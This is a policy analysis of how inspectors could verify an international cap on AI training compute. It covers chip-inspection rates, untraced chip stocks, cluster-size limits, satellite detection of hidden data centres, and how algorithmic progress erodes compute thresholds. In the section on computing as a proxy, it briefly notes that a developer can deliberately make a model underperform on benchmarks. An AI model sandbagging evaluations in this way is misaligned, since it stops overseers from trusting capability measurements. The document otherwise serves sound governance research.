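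s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × T_m / T

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day, T_m is the monitoring period in days, and T is the length of the run in days. The run needs a share q = H / (a × T × C) of the owner's chips, where H is the training limit in FLOP, a is one chip's output per day, and C is the number of chips the owner has.

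An owner might have 100,000 H100s and face a limit equal to the computing used to train Google's PaLM model, 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP. A 30-day run of that size needs 988 chips working at full speed, about 1% of the owner's stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.94% chance of holding evidence of the run. To have a 90% chance of finding evidence, inspectors need to check 245 chips every 30 days, or about 2,980 a year.

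Shavit's results for other limits use the same settings:

| Size of the forbidden run | FLOP | Checks a year, owner with 100,000 H100s | Checks a year, owner with 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected 280-billion-parameter model | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected 1-trillion-parameter model | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

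Large runs are easier to catch because they leave evidence on more chips. The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit. A snapshot taken before such a run passes the limit can't prove a violation, since the owner could still have stopped in time, so the evidence has to come from the second half of the run.

For a worldwide system, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of 10^25 FLOP. Under those assumptions, the system would need about 232,000 chip checks a year. If one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, the checks would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

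The same visits would help verify the inventory, because each check starts with the chip's serial number. Inspectors would examine about 19,000 chips a month, so if about 1,200 of the 10 million were missing, they would have a 90% chance each month of asking for at least one missing chip. At three times the speed of an H100, those 1,200 chips equal about 3,600 H100s, close to the 3,215 that could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

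Shavit's estimate has held up fairly well as the world's stock has grown. The number of checks depends on the stock's total computing power, and 20.2 million chips as fast as an H100 would have only two-thirds of the power he assumed. The formula then gives about 154,000 checks a year. If those chips were three times as fast, it would give about 463,000. At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, both figures would be ten times as large, and a worldwide system would need between 1,500 and 4,600 inspectors. Shavit claimed only that an agency about the size of the IAEA could monitor runs of 10^25 FLOP or more.

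The estimate also assumes that every chip can save reliable snapshots and that inspectors know who owns it. Many existing chips don't meet these conditions.

### Chips that no inventory includes

An agreement would have to begin with an opening inventory, and the current gap in public data is far larger than any plausible recording error. Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million chips to a specific company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They use this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose because it assumes that one owner has gathered all the untraced chips in one place.

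Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, and inspectors can't check its serial number without knowing which building to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI had identified facilities housing just 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

The size of the gap also depends on whether the million refers to individual chips or H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten write of chips, while Epoch AI has also published world totals in H100-equivalents. A million H100-equivalents would be 311 times the 3,215 needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP, and about 3,100 times the 322 needed for 10^24. If the million are individual chips with a quarter of an H100's speed, the gap is only 250,000 H100-equivalents, which is still 78 times the threshold for 10^25. Only the loosest proposals set a threshold that the gap would exceed in one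 unit but not the other. At 10^27 FLOP, a 90-day run needs 321,500 H100-equivalents, which is more than 250,000 but less than a million.

Some of the untraced chips may have been smuggled past American export controls, but these figures can't show how many. Smuggled chips could be among the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China or the 3.36 million with other owners. They could also be among the traced chips, if the company that bought them secretly passed them on. If smugglers had handled 1% of the 4.5 million untraced chips, that would be 45,000 chips, or 14 times the threshold for 10^25 FLOP if each were as fast as an H100.

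Smuggled chips are also the least likely to appear in an opening inventory, because owners who declared them would have to admit how they got them. An amnesty for owners who declare such chips might add more of them to the inventory than a stricter count would, though it would reward people who broke the law.

### An inquiry level and a concern level

A declared stock could have two thresholds for missing chips. Inspectors would use an inquiry level, based on the expected recording error, to identify shortfalls too large to be routine. The concern level would be the point at which governments should treat the missing chips as enough to complete a prohibited run. In the example, the inquiry level is 2,470 missing chips. If inspectors and governments together need 90 days to stop a run, the concern level is 3,215 for a training cap of 10^25 FLOP and 322 for a cap of 10^24.

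Under the cap of 10^25, a shortfall reaches the inquiry level before the concern level, so inspectors start looking while the missing chips are still too few for a 90-day run, even if someone stole them all. The inspectors can then trace the serial numbers, and only the chips they can't account for count towards the concern level.

Under the cap of 10^24, by contrast, an ordinary honest gap of 1,400 chips is more than four times the concern level of 322. If someone takes 322 chips, the measured shortfall has only about a 12% chance of reaching the inquiry level, compared with 5% when nobody has taken any. Lowering the inquiry level to 322 wouldn't help, because honest errors would then trigger an inquiry in about 95% of years. Inspectors have the same problem when they look for the loss of a single SQ at a large plutonium plant.

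Better records can bring the inquiry level down. The table repeats the calculation for different shares of wrongly recorded changes, assuming each time that the standard deviation is half the share:

| Share of changes wrongly recorded | Expected honest gap | Inquiry level | Multiple of 322 | Multiple of 3,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 230 | 340 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1,400 | 2,470 | 7.7 | 0.8 |
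| 5% | 6,600 | 11,950 | 37 | 3.7 |

If owners get 99.9% of changes right, the inquiry level would fall almost to 322. If they get only 95% right, a yearly count isn't enough to protect even the cap of 10^25.

When the inquiry level is higher than the concern level, inspectors can't wait for a shortfall to look unusual. They would have to trace every missing serial number routinely. If 1,400 chips were missing, they would need to account for at least 1,079 to bring the rest below 322. That would take a lot of paperwork, but an owner who has kept repair tickets, sales contracts and scrap receipts could do most of it.

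Owners would also have to explain missing chips quickly. If they take an average of 30 days per chip, 1,400 missing chips add up to 42,000 H100-days of unverified time, more than the 29,000 that a run of 10^24 FLOP requires. If they take ten days, the total is 14,000, or about half of what the run requires.

Shavit's scheme includes a simple version of an inquiry level. Owners would report resold or damaged chips to keep the directory up to date, and if an owner lost a large number of chips or destroyed them beyond recognition, the verifier could investigate whether the owner was lying. Shavit expected such cases to be rare and didn't say how many chips would count as a large number. In the example of a million chips, 30,000 fail and 50,000 are scrapped every year, so destroyed chips would be routine and inspectors would need a numerical threshold for deciding which losses to investigate.

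## Whether to set the chip threshold by danger or by what can be detected

If 322 missing chips are enough for a prohibited run, a threshold based on danger can be lower than the gap that honest mistakes leave in the records. A gap of a few hundred chips would be less worrying if satellites could reveal any hidden site where 300 chips had been gathered, but they can't. Researchers disagree about what should follow. Some would set a very low limit because small clusters can be dangerous together, while others doubt the value of a limit that inspectors can't enforce. Still others think governments have to decide how much uncertainty they will accept, and that technical facts can only narrow the choice.

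### A limit of 16 chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the lowest limit. Owners must keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, open to inspectors. States have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find all such clusters on their territory and bring them under monitoring. A single 16-chip cluster would need about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so it poses little threat on its own. The rule mainly guards against pooling clusters, since 21 of them could finish the same run in 90 days if linking them caused no loss of efficiency.

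The limit also has practical advantages. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few individuals own that many, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. The owner of a cluster that size could experiment freely on a small scale, because at 40% utilisation it would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the draft requires approval for a training run.

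Scher and colleagues admit that a limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce. They think that finding data centres with 100,000 chips is easy and that finding those with 10,000 is probably manageable. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, though they accept that the limit might have to fall to eight.

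A rule can be useful even if inspectors can't find every violation. Suppose police searching a warehouse find 200 undeclared AI chips. If the legal limit is 10,000, they have to prove that the chips were used in a prohibited run, and the owner controls most of the evidence. If the limit is 16, the undeclared cluster is itself a violation. Nuclear safeguards work in much the same way, since violations there have no minimum size. A low limit also gives technicians a clear reason to report an unregistered server room, even if they don't know what the chips are doing.

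The first version of the draft measured clusters only by computing speed. It already treated chips that worked together over a network as one cluster, so it banned training a model across many small, unregistered sites. But as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out, inspectors would have struggled to enforce that ban. Each site could stay below the limit, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny being part of anything larger.

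A MIRI researcher reviewed published work on distributed training and built a simulator to estimate how well such training would work at a larger scale. As a result, MIRI added the draft's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which it announced in April 2026. MIRI claims that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and forces a violator to use five times as many sites.

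These estimates extrapolate from published experiments to untested scales, and MIRI announced them in a summary before publishing the full study. Doubling the cost would also deter a company more than a government. The larger number of sites may matter more, because somebody has to install and maintain the chips at each one. MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites and argues that nobody could guarantee that every technician would keep quiet.

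That is plausible for a frontier-scale model, but the draft prohibits much smaller runs. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 21 sites 90 days, by the simple calculation above. Slow connections and the memory limit would raise the number of sites needed, but even 200 would be far easier to keep secret than 20,000.

### What inspectors can see from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten provide the best figures for setting a limit no lower than inspectors can enforce, though they don't recommend a particular limit. They estimate the size at which each enforcement method stops working. For finding hidden data centres, their estimate is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so a 10 MW site would hold about 7,700 chips.

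Larger data centres are easier to detect because chips turn their electricity into heat, which the owner has to remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as the features that distinguish AI data centres in satellite images. A 10 MW data centre can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it typically needs an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with an array of them stands out.

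An owner of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The table combines the findings of Koopmanschap and Barten with the time each site would need for a prohibited run at 40% utilisation:

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Chance of finding it if nobody conceals it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
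|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very low | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Low | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Fairly high | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | High | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

The 10 MW figure relies heavily on a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In the sample that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

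Four misses are weak evidence that small sites are undetectable. A program that could find half of them would still miss all four about one time in 16. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might work on sites well below 10,000 H100-equivalents. The perfect score on larger sites calls for similar caution, because if it came from 20 sites, for example, it would still be compatible with missing about one in seven.

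False alarms matter too. A program that wrongly flagged one building in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms in a search of a million buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten sensibly recommend using satellite images as a first filter and confirming suspicions with other evidence.

They acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis of public data. That analysis shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI, which also uses public sources, as warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many data centres below 100 MW could together provide significant computing.

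Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Electricity records help only partly. A power company can see a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the records. Sensors can pick up noise and vibration from an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underwater sites less likely than underground or disguised sites on land, but they don't dismiss the risk.

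Despite these uncertainties, there is a good case for a limit that inspectors can enforce. A government that obeys an unenforceable limit can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A higher limit also leaves inspectors a manageable number of sites to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

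A site just below a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days. Such a limit offers real protection only under the loosest cap, 10^27 FLOP, which the site would need eight years to reach. If someone hid 100,000 H100-equivalents, they could reach even that cap within ten months. The IAEA had a similar problem when it based its target for large plutonium plants on the smallest loss it could detect.

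### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban required inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, while the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from seismology.

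Suppose instruments recorded 100 suspicious tremors a year and one was a nuclear test. Inspectors who chose tremors at random would have a 3% chance of finding the test with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. They would do better if they chose the most suspicious tremors, but no seismologist could have shown that three visits were worthless and seven were enough. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

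Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, takes his broader argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Instruments have detection limits, evasion takes resources, and false alarms occur at measurable rates. These facts rule out some standards, but governments still have to choose among the rest. Politicians can also exploit uncertainty. Muffling an underground explosion was physically possible, but during the test-ban debate nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents of the ban assumed that it would be easy, while supporters emphasised the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

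Daley expects similar arguments over AI. Negotiators will have to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Some objections will expose real weaknesses, and others will come from people who want the agreement to fail.

Better monitoring may not settle the disagreement, because inspectors who learn more about a rival's chips may also learn about its research and military capacity. A government that fears spying will allow less access, which increases the other side's doubts and leads it to demand more access. Daley suggests that governments test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, using agreed assumptions about how a violator would behave. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades on methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks similar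 work for AI would need to go much faster.

His argument is convincing about detection probabilities, since nobody can measure whether a 50% chance of catching a violator is good enough. It is less helpful for choosing a number of chips. In 1963, five inspections would have been an obvious compromise. A compromise between 16 and 10,000 chips might be 400, their geometric mean. But 400 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 72 days, and a satellite would be unlikely to detect them. A limit of 400 would therefore lose most of the safety of the lower limit and be barely easier to enforce.

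The right choice also depends on what the agreement is for. Daley has in mind an agreement that reduces the risk of surprise by having the United States and China declare their large training runs, which they may still carry out. Missing a few small runs would do it little harm. MIRI wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and it believes a single failure could kill everyone. If MIRI is right, even a small chance of missing a dangerous run is hard to accept.

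Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty as a precedent for introducing their limit in stages. States could bring clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, then move on to smaller ones. They recognise that the delay would give states more time to hide chips. The treaty also shows the danger of leaving the later stages unfinished. Underground tests were still important enough in 1974 for the two powers to agree to limit them to 150 kilotons. A permanent exemption for small clusters could likewise encourage developers to move prohibited training to them.

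Governments could instead set two thresholds. They could prohibit undeclared clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and separately require inspectors to have, say, a 90% chance of finding a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents within 90 days. The gap between the law and its enforcement would then be public. Opponents would still use that gap against the agreement, but they would find it harder to claim they had uncovered it.

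### Whether tracking from the factory can replace the search

A limit of 16 would be much easier to defend if inspectors didn't have to search for hidden clusters. They could register each chip at the factory, follow it to a declared site and later ask to see it. If no chip reached an undeclared site, nobody could build a hidden cluster of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this tracking doesn't depend on the size of the limit. If it works, inspectors need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. Weak satellite detection would then be a poor reason to choose a high limit.

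Tracking new chips is plausible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, three firms produce nearly all the specialised memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could concentrate on a small number of plants. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, production would halt at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor.

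Arms control offers a partial precedent. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors monitor the gates of certain former missile factories, where they could weigh large vehicles and sometimes x-ray them. Unlike a missile, an AI chip fits in a bag, so inspectors at a chip plant would also need production records that account for every chip, including the faulty ones.

Factory tracking could still fail later in a chip's life. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that theft in transit becomes a bigger problem when a violator needs fewer chips. Records would also have to be extremely accurate, or honest mistakes could hide a theft. China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to plants there too.

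Chips that companies have already sold are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. New, tracked chips may soon greatly outnumber the old ones, but the old ones could still complete as large a training run as before.

Suppose one owner had collected a million untraced H100-equivalents, roughly the most that is consistent with public data, and half of the chips still working failed every two years. After a little over three years, the owner would have too few working chips for a 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP. It would take about 17 years to rule out a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP, and about 23 years for 10^24. Waiting for old chips to wear out is therefore reasonable under the loosest cap, but it would be a very poor plan under MIRI's.

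*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, considers how to combine several methods so that a violator who defeats one still has to defeat the others. It describes six layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of use, such as power consumption
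- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer should eventually be able to cover the whole task, from checking declared training runs to ruling out hidden clusters. The system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a violator will look for that part. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, a sensible violator would use a hidden site and face a 30% chance of discovery, however well inspectors monitored declared chips.

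Some of these methods could replace a physical search. A chip might be designed to run only if it regularly received permission, which would make it useless at a hidden site. Inspectors could also follow each chip's chain of custody, as in factory tracking. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the security features in current chips probably could not withstand a determined government, and replacing insecure chips would be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million new H100s would cost $120 billion. Even with secure chips, inspectors would first have to find the factories and perhaps the older clusters.

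Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start much sooner, but they would probably work better against large projects. Suppose each person who knew about a hidden cluster had an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report would be 87% if 200 people knew and 18% if 20 did. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it offers little support for the idea that inspectors could reliably find clusters of just over 16 chips.

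On this evidence, factory tracking could largely replace the search for chips made after an agreement begins, but not the search for those already in circulation. The longer governments wait to start a register, the more chips inspectors will have to find. Governments could start one before agreeing on a limit, because inspectors would need the same records whether the limit was 16 chips or 10,000.

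## Whether a chip threshold stays valid as algorithms and hardware improve

The IAEA has kept its figure of 8 kg for plutonium since 1977. The physics of a chain reaction doesn't change, but bomb designs can improve, which is why Cochran and Paine wanted to cut the figure to 1 kg. Even by their account, it took half a century of better designs to justify that eightfold cut, whereas the number of chips needed for a dangerous model could fall by more than a factor of eight in two years.

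Governments might cap training at, say, 10^25 FLOP because they expect larger runs to produce dangerous models. If developers later learn to train equally capable models with 10^24 FLOP, they can produce dangerous models while staying well below the cap. A violator would then need only a tenth as many missing chips to train such a model in the same time.

### What makes the number out of date

Better algorithms and training data have probably the largest effect, because they reduce the computing needed for a given capability.

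Faster chips are easier to allow for, because inspectors count in H100-equivalents. If a chip were two and a half times as fast as an H100, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 1,286 of them, but the threshold would still be 3,215 H100-equivalents. Falling prices also matter, because they let more people afford a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. At $30,000 each, 3,215 H100s cost about $96 million. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about $57 million two years later.

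Developers can also improve a model after its main training run through post-training, which can, for example, teach it to reason step by step. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that compute thresholds would stop working if developers got most of their gains by improving existing models with little additional compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, though they acknowledged that the link between the main run's size and a model's capabilities had weakened. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues guards against this with a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training, but that cap would become outdated as post-training methods improved.

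Finally, users can get more out of a finished model by using more computing on each task. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem one time in ten, and a separate program can check its answers. If the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one correct solution. This involves no training, so a training cap doesn't apply. Erben and colleagues leave such computing out of a threshold for developers because it takes place after the developer's work is done. Inspectors can't ignore it so easily, because missing chips could be used to run a model rather than train one.

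### How fast the computing requirement falls

The most widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress is that the computing needed to train a language model to a given accuracy falls about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that show how well language models predicted standard collections of text. It fitted an equation in which a year of progress has the same effect as enlarging the model and its training data by fixed percentages. It estimated that the computing needed halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction a year. The 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 14 months (a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction a year). The estimate covers only the main training run.

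Predicting text is a narrow test, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then used the equation

C = k × ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F is the training computing in FLOP, k is the benefit of extra computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training method and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for the same score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

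The result is very sensitive to k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives a 4-fold reduction per year, while using Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold reduction. The full range is from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, its author tracked the least computing any model had used to reach that score and measured how quickly this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction was 16-fold per year, and an average weighted towards the scores the author trusted most was about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

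The estimates in the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* are noisy. The reductions at individual scores range from about 2 times a year to nearly 30,000, because some lines pass through only a few models. One reader argued that two inefficient early models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. When the author left them out, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell only to 44, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader also objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models use more computing for each answer. Both make the training requirement seem to fall faster than it does, and the author accepted them as limitations.

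The two still made similar predictions. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The author predicted that within a year someone would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the reader predicted 3 × 10^23, both well below the cap.

### The effect on 3,215 chips

The table applies the central estimates to the 3,215 H100s that could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. It assumes that governments want to prevent the same capability throughout. The last column shows when 16 H100s, the draft agreement's limit for an unmonitored cluster, would be enough to reach that capability.

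| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1,072 | 357 | 4.8 years |
| 6 times | 536 | 89 | 3.0 years |
| 16 times | 201 | 13 | 1.9 years |
| 60 times | 54 | Fewer than one | 1.3 years |

Even the slowest of these rates, a threefold yearly reduction, would soon make it hard for inspectors to tell a dangerous shortfall from honest mistakes. In the earlier example of a stock of a million chips, a shortfall looked unusual only above 2,470 chips. The number of chips needed for a dangerous run would fall below that level within three months. After two years, governments that had chosen the cap of 10^25 FLOP would need records almost as accurate as the cap of 10^24 requires today.

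The last row implies that one H100 could do in 90 days what had taken 3,215 H100s two years earlier, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone can extrapolate the highest rate for long.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates measure different kinds of progress. MIRI's figure describes catch-up, meaning how quickly a later developer can match an existing model with less computing. The later developer knows that the goal is achievable and can often use the earlier model as a teacher, training a smaller model on its output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the computing. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way from their main 2025 estimate because the teacher's computing could distort the measured link between a model's capabilities and its own final training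 run. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier, where nobody has a better model to learn from.

Which rate applies to a chip threshold depends on what governments want to prevent. If they want to stop a violator from secretly reproducing a dangerous model that already exists, the catch-up rate is the right one. If they want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, the slower frontier rates are more relevant, because a violator would have no existing superintelligence to learn from. MIRI's agreement mainly has the second aim, so its estimate of 60-fold a year probably overstates how fast the cap of 10^24 FLOP would lose its value.

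The word "algorithmic" may also be misleading. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, a model six years newer would be a million times more efficient. Epoch AI's article questions whether design changes alone could explain so large a gain and suggests that better training data accounts for much of it. Its best guess is still about 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

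Another possible explanation is that some improvements save more computing in larger runs. The article describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of computing, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. Progress would then come in rare jumps instead of at a steady yearly rate. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times as large.

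If large runs benefit most, the threshold might fall more slowly as it got lower, because each new improvement would apply to a smaller run and save a smaller share of the computing. The rates in the table would then overstate the decline in later years.

### Whether restricting research would help

An agreement that limits large training runs also limits the experiments researchers use to develop better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances took a great deal of computing to develop and test. Researchers couldn't simply find them in small experiments and scale them up. If this remains true, a cap on training would slow the progress that makes the cap obsolete, and historical rates would overstate how quickly algorithms would improve under an agreement.

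But a restriction on research can't undo what people have already published, and improving training data may take fewer large experiments than developing a new design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also points out that AI systems may take over the intellectual work behind algorithmic progress relatively early, which could speed up that progress. Inspectors would also find a research restriction harder to enforce than a cap on training, because they can't detect a useful idea by counting chips. It therefore seems reasonable to use a research restriction to make a threshold last longer, while still revising the threshold.

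### Whether computing is too poor a proxy

Some critics think this instability makes computing the wrong thing to regulate. In a 2024 critique discussed by Erben and colleagues, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between computing and capability is becoming less predictable and that small models often outperform larger ones. She also objected that the legal thresholds lacked a clear scientific basis, ignored data quality, and could soon become obsolete as technology changed.

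Erben and colleagues concede much of this but argue that the alternatives are worse. A developer can estimate how much computing a training run will use before it begins, and outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but only after training, and a developer can deliberately make a model underperform on them. A limit based on cost would need regular correction for falling prices as well as for better algorithms.

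Their other reply is that a threshold doesn't have to identify every dangerous model. The EU's AI Act lets officials designate a model as a systemic risk even if its developer used less than 10^25 FLOP. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues similarly treat the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and say it needs an update mechanism. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, co-wrote both works, so they aren't fully independent support for the idea.

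This defence is stronger for a law that imposes reporting duties than for a ban on training. If the EU's filter misses a small but dangerous model, officials can examine it once it is on the market, whereas inspectors who dismiss 300 missing chips as too few to matter may never see the model trained on them. But computing is still the best measure inspectors have when chips go missing, because there is no model to test. Daley similarly defends monitoring training computing in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination that leave evidence before the model is finished, but he doesn't think this will work permanently.

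### Ways to keep the number current

According to Erben and colleagues, the AI Act provides for updating its 10^25 FLOP threshold as technology develops. Drafters have to decide what a threshold is for before they decide how to revise it. If the EU wants to cover every model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2024, a threefold yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that capability would lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. If it wants to cover only the most advanced models, whose training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the threshold should instead rise to between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP over the same period, more than 100 times the lower figure.

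Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim and recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They expected hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2026, more than officials could examine properly. An agreement meant to prevent a dangerous capability must instead lower its threshold, even if that gives inspectors more work.

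A scheduled review would give developers the most stability between revisions. Erben and colleagues suggest two a year, which is sensible because a large training run typically takes two to six months. The threshold would still be somewhat out of date before each review. In six months, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 1.7 if the yearly reduction were threefold, and by nearly 8 if it were sixtyfold. Developers who expected a stricter limit could also rush to start a run before the review. Revisions would probably take much longer under a treaty that required every member's consent.

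A technical body with the power to amend the threshold could respond as soon as the evidence changed. Erben and colleagues tentatively favour continuous assessment by a dedicated regulator, partly because it would build lasting expertise. Algorithmic breakthroughs also tend to come suddenly. Under continuous assessment, though, a developer might plan a lawful run and find it prohibited before it was finished. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing non-binding forecasts of future limits. Governments might also hesitate to let experts tighten a ban, since a change that looks technical could stop an expensive national project. Daley expects disputes over when better algorithms have made a compute limit obsolete.

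An automatic reduction would be the most predictable method, because everyone could calculate the limit years ahead. An agreement might divide its cap by three each year, so that 10^25 FLOP became 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, the cap would be four times too high after two years and 16 times too high after four. If progress stalled, the cap would keep falling and prohibit harmless work.

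Erben and colleagues also consider an automatic rule that sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. This could suit a law that follows the frontier, though developers would find it hard to plan around a limit that depended on their competitors' training runs. The rule would make little sense as a cap on training, because if nobody could lawfully exceed it, each new generation of runs would be a tenth the size of the last, whatever happened to algorithms.

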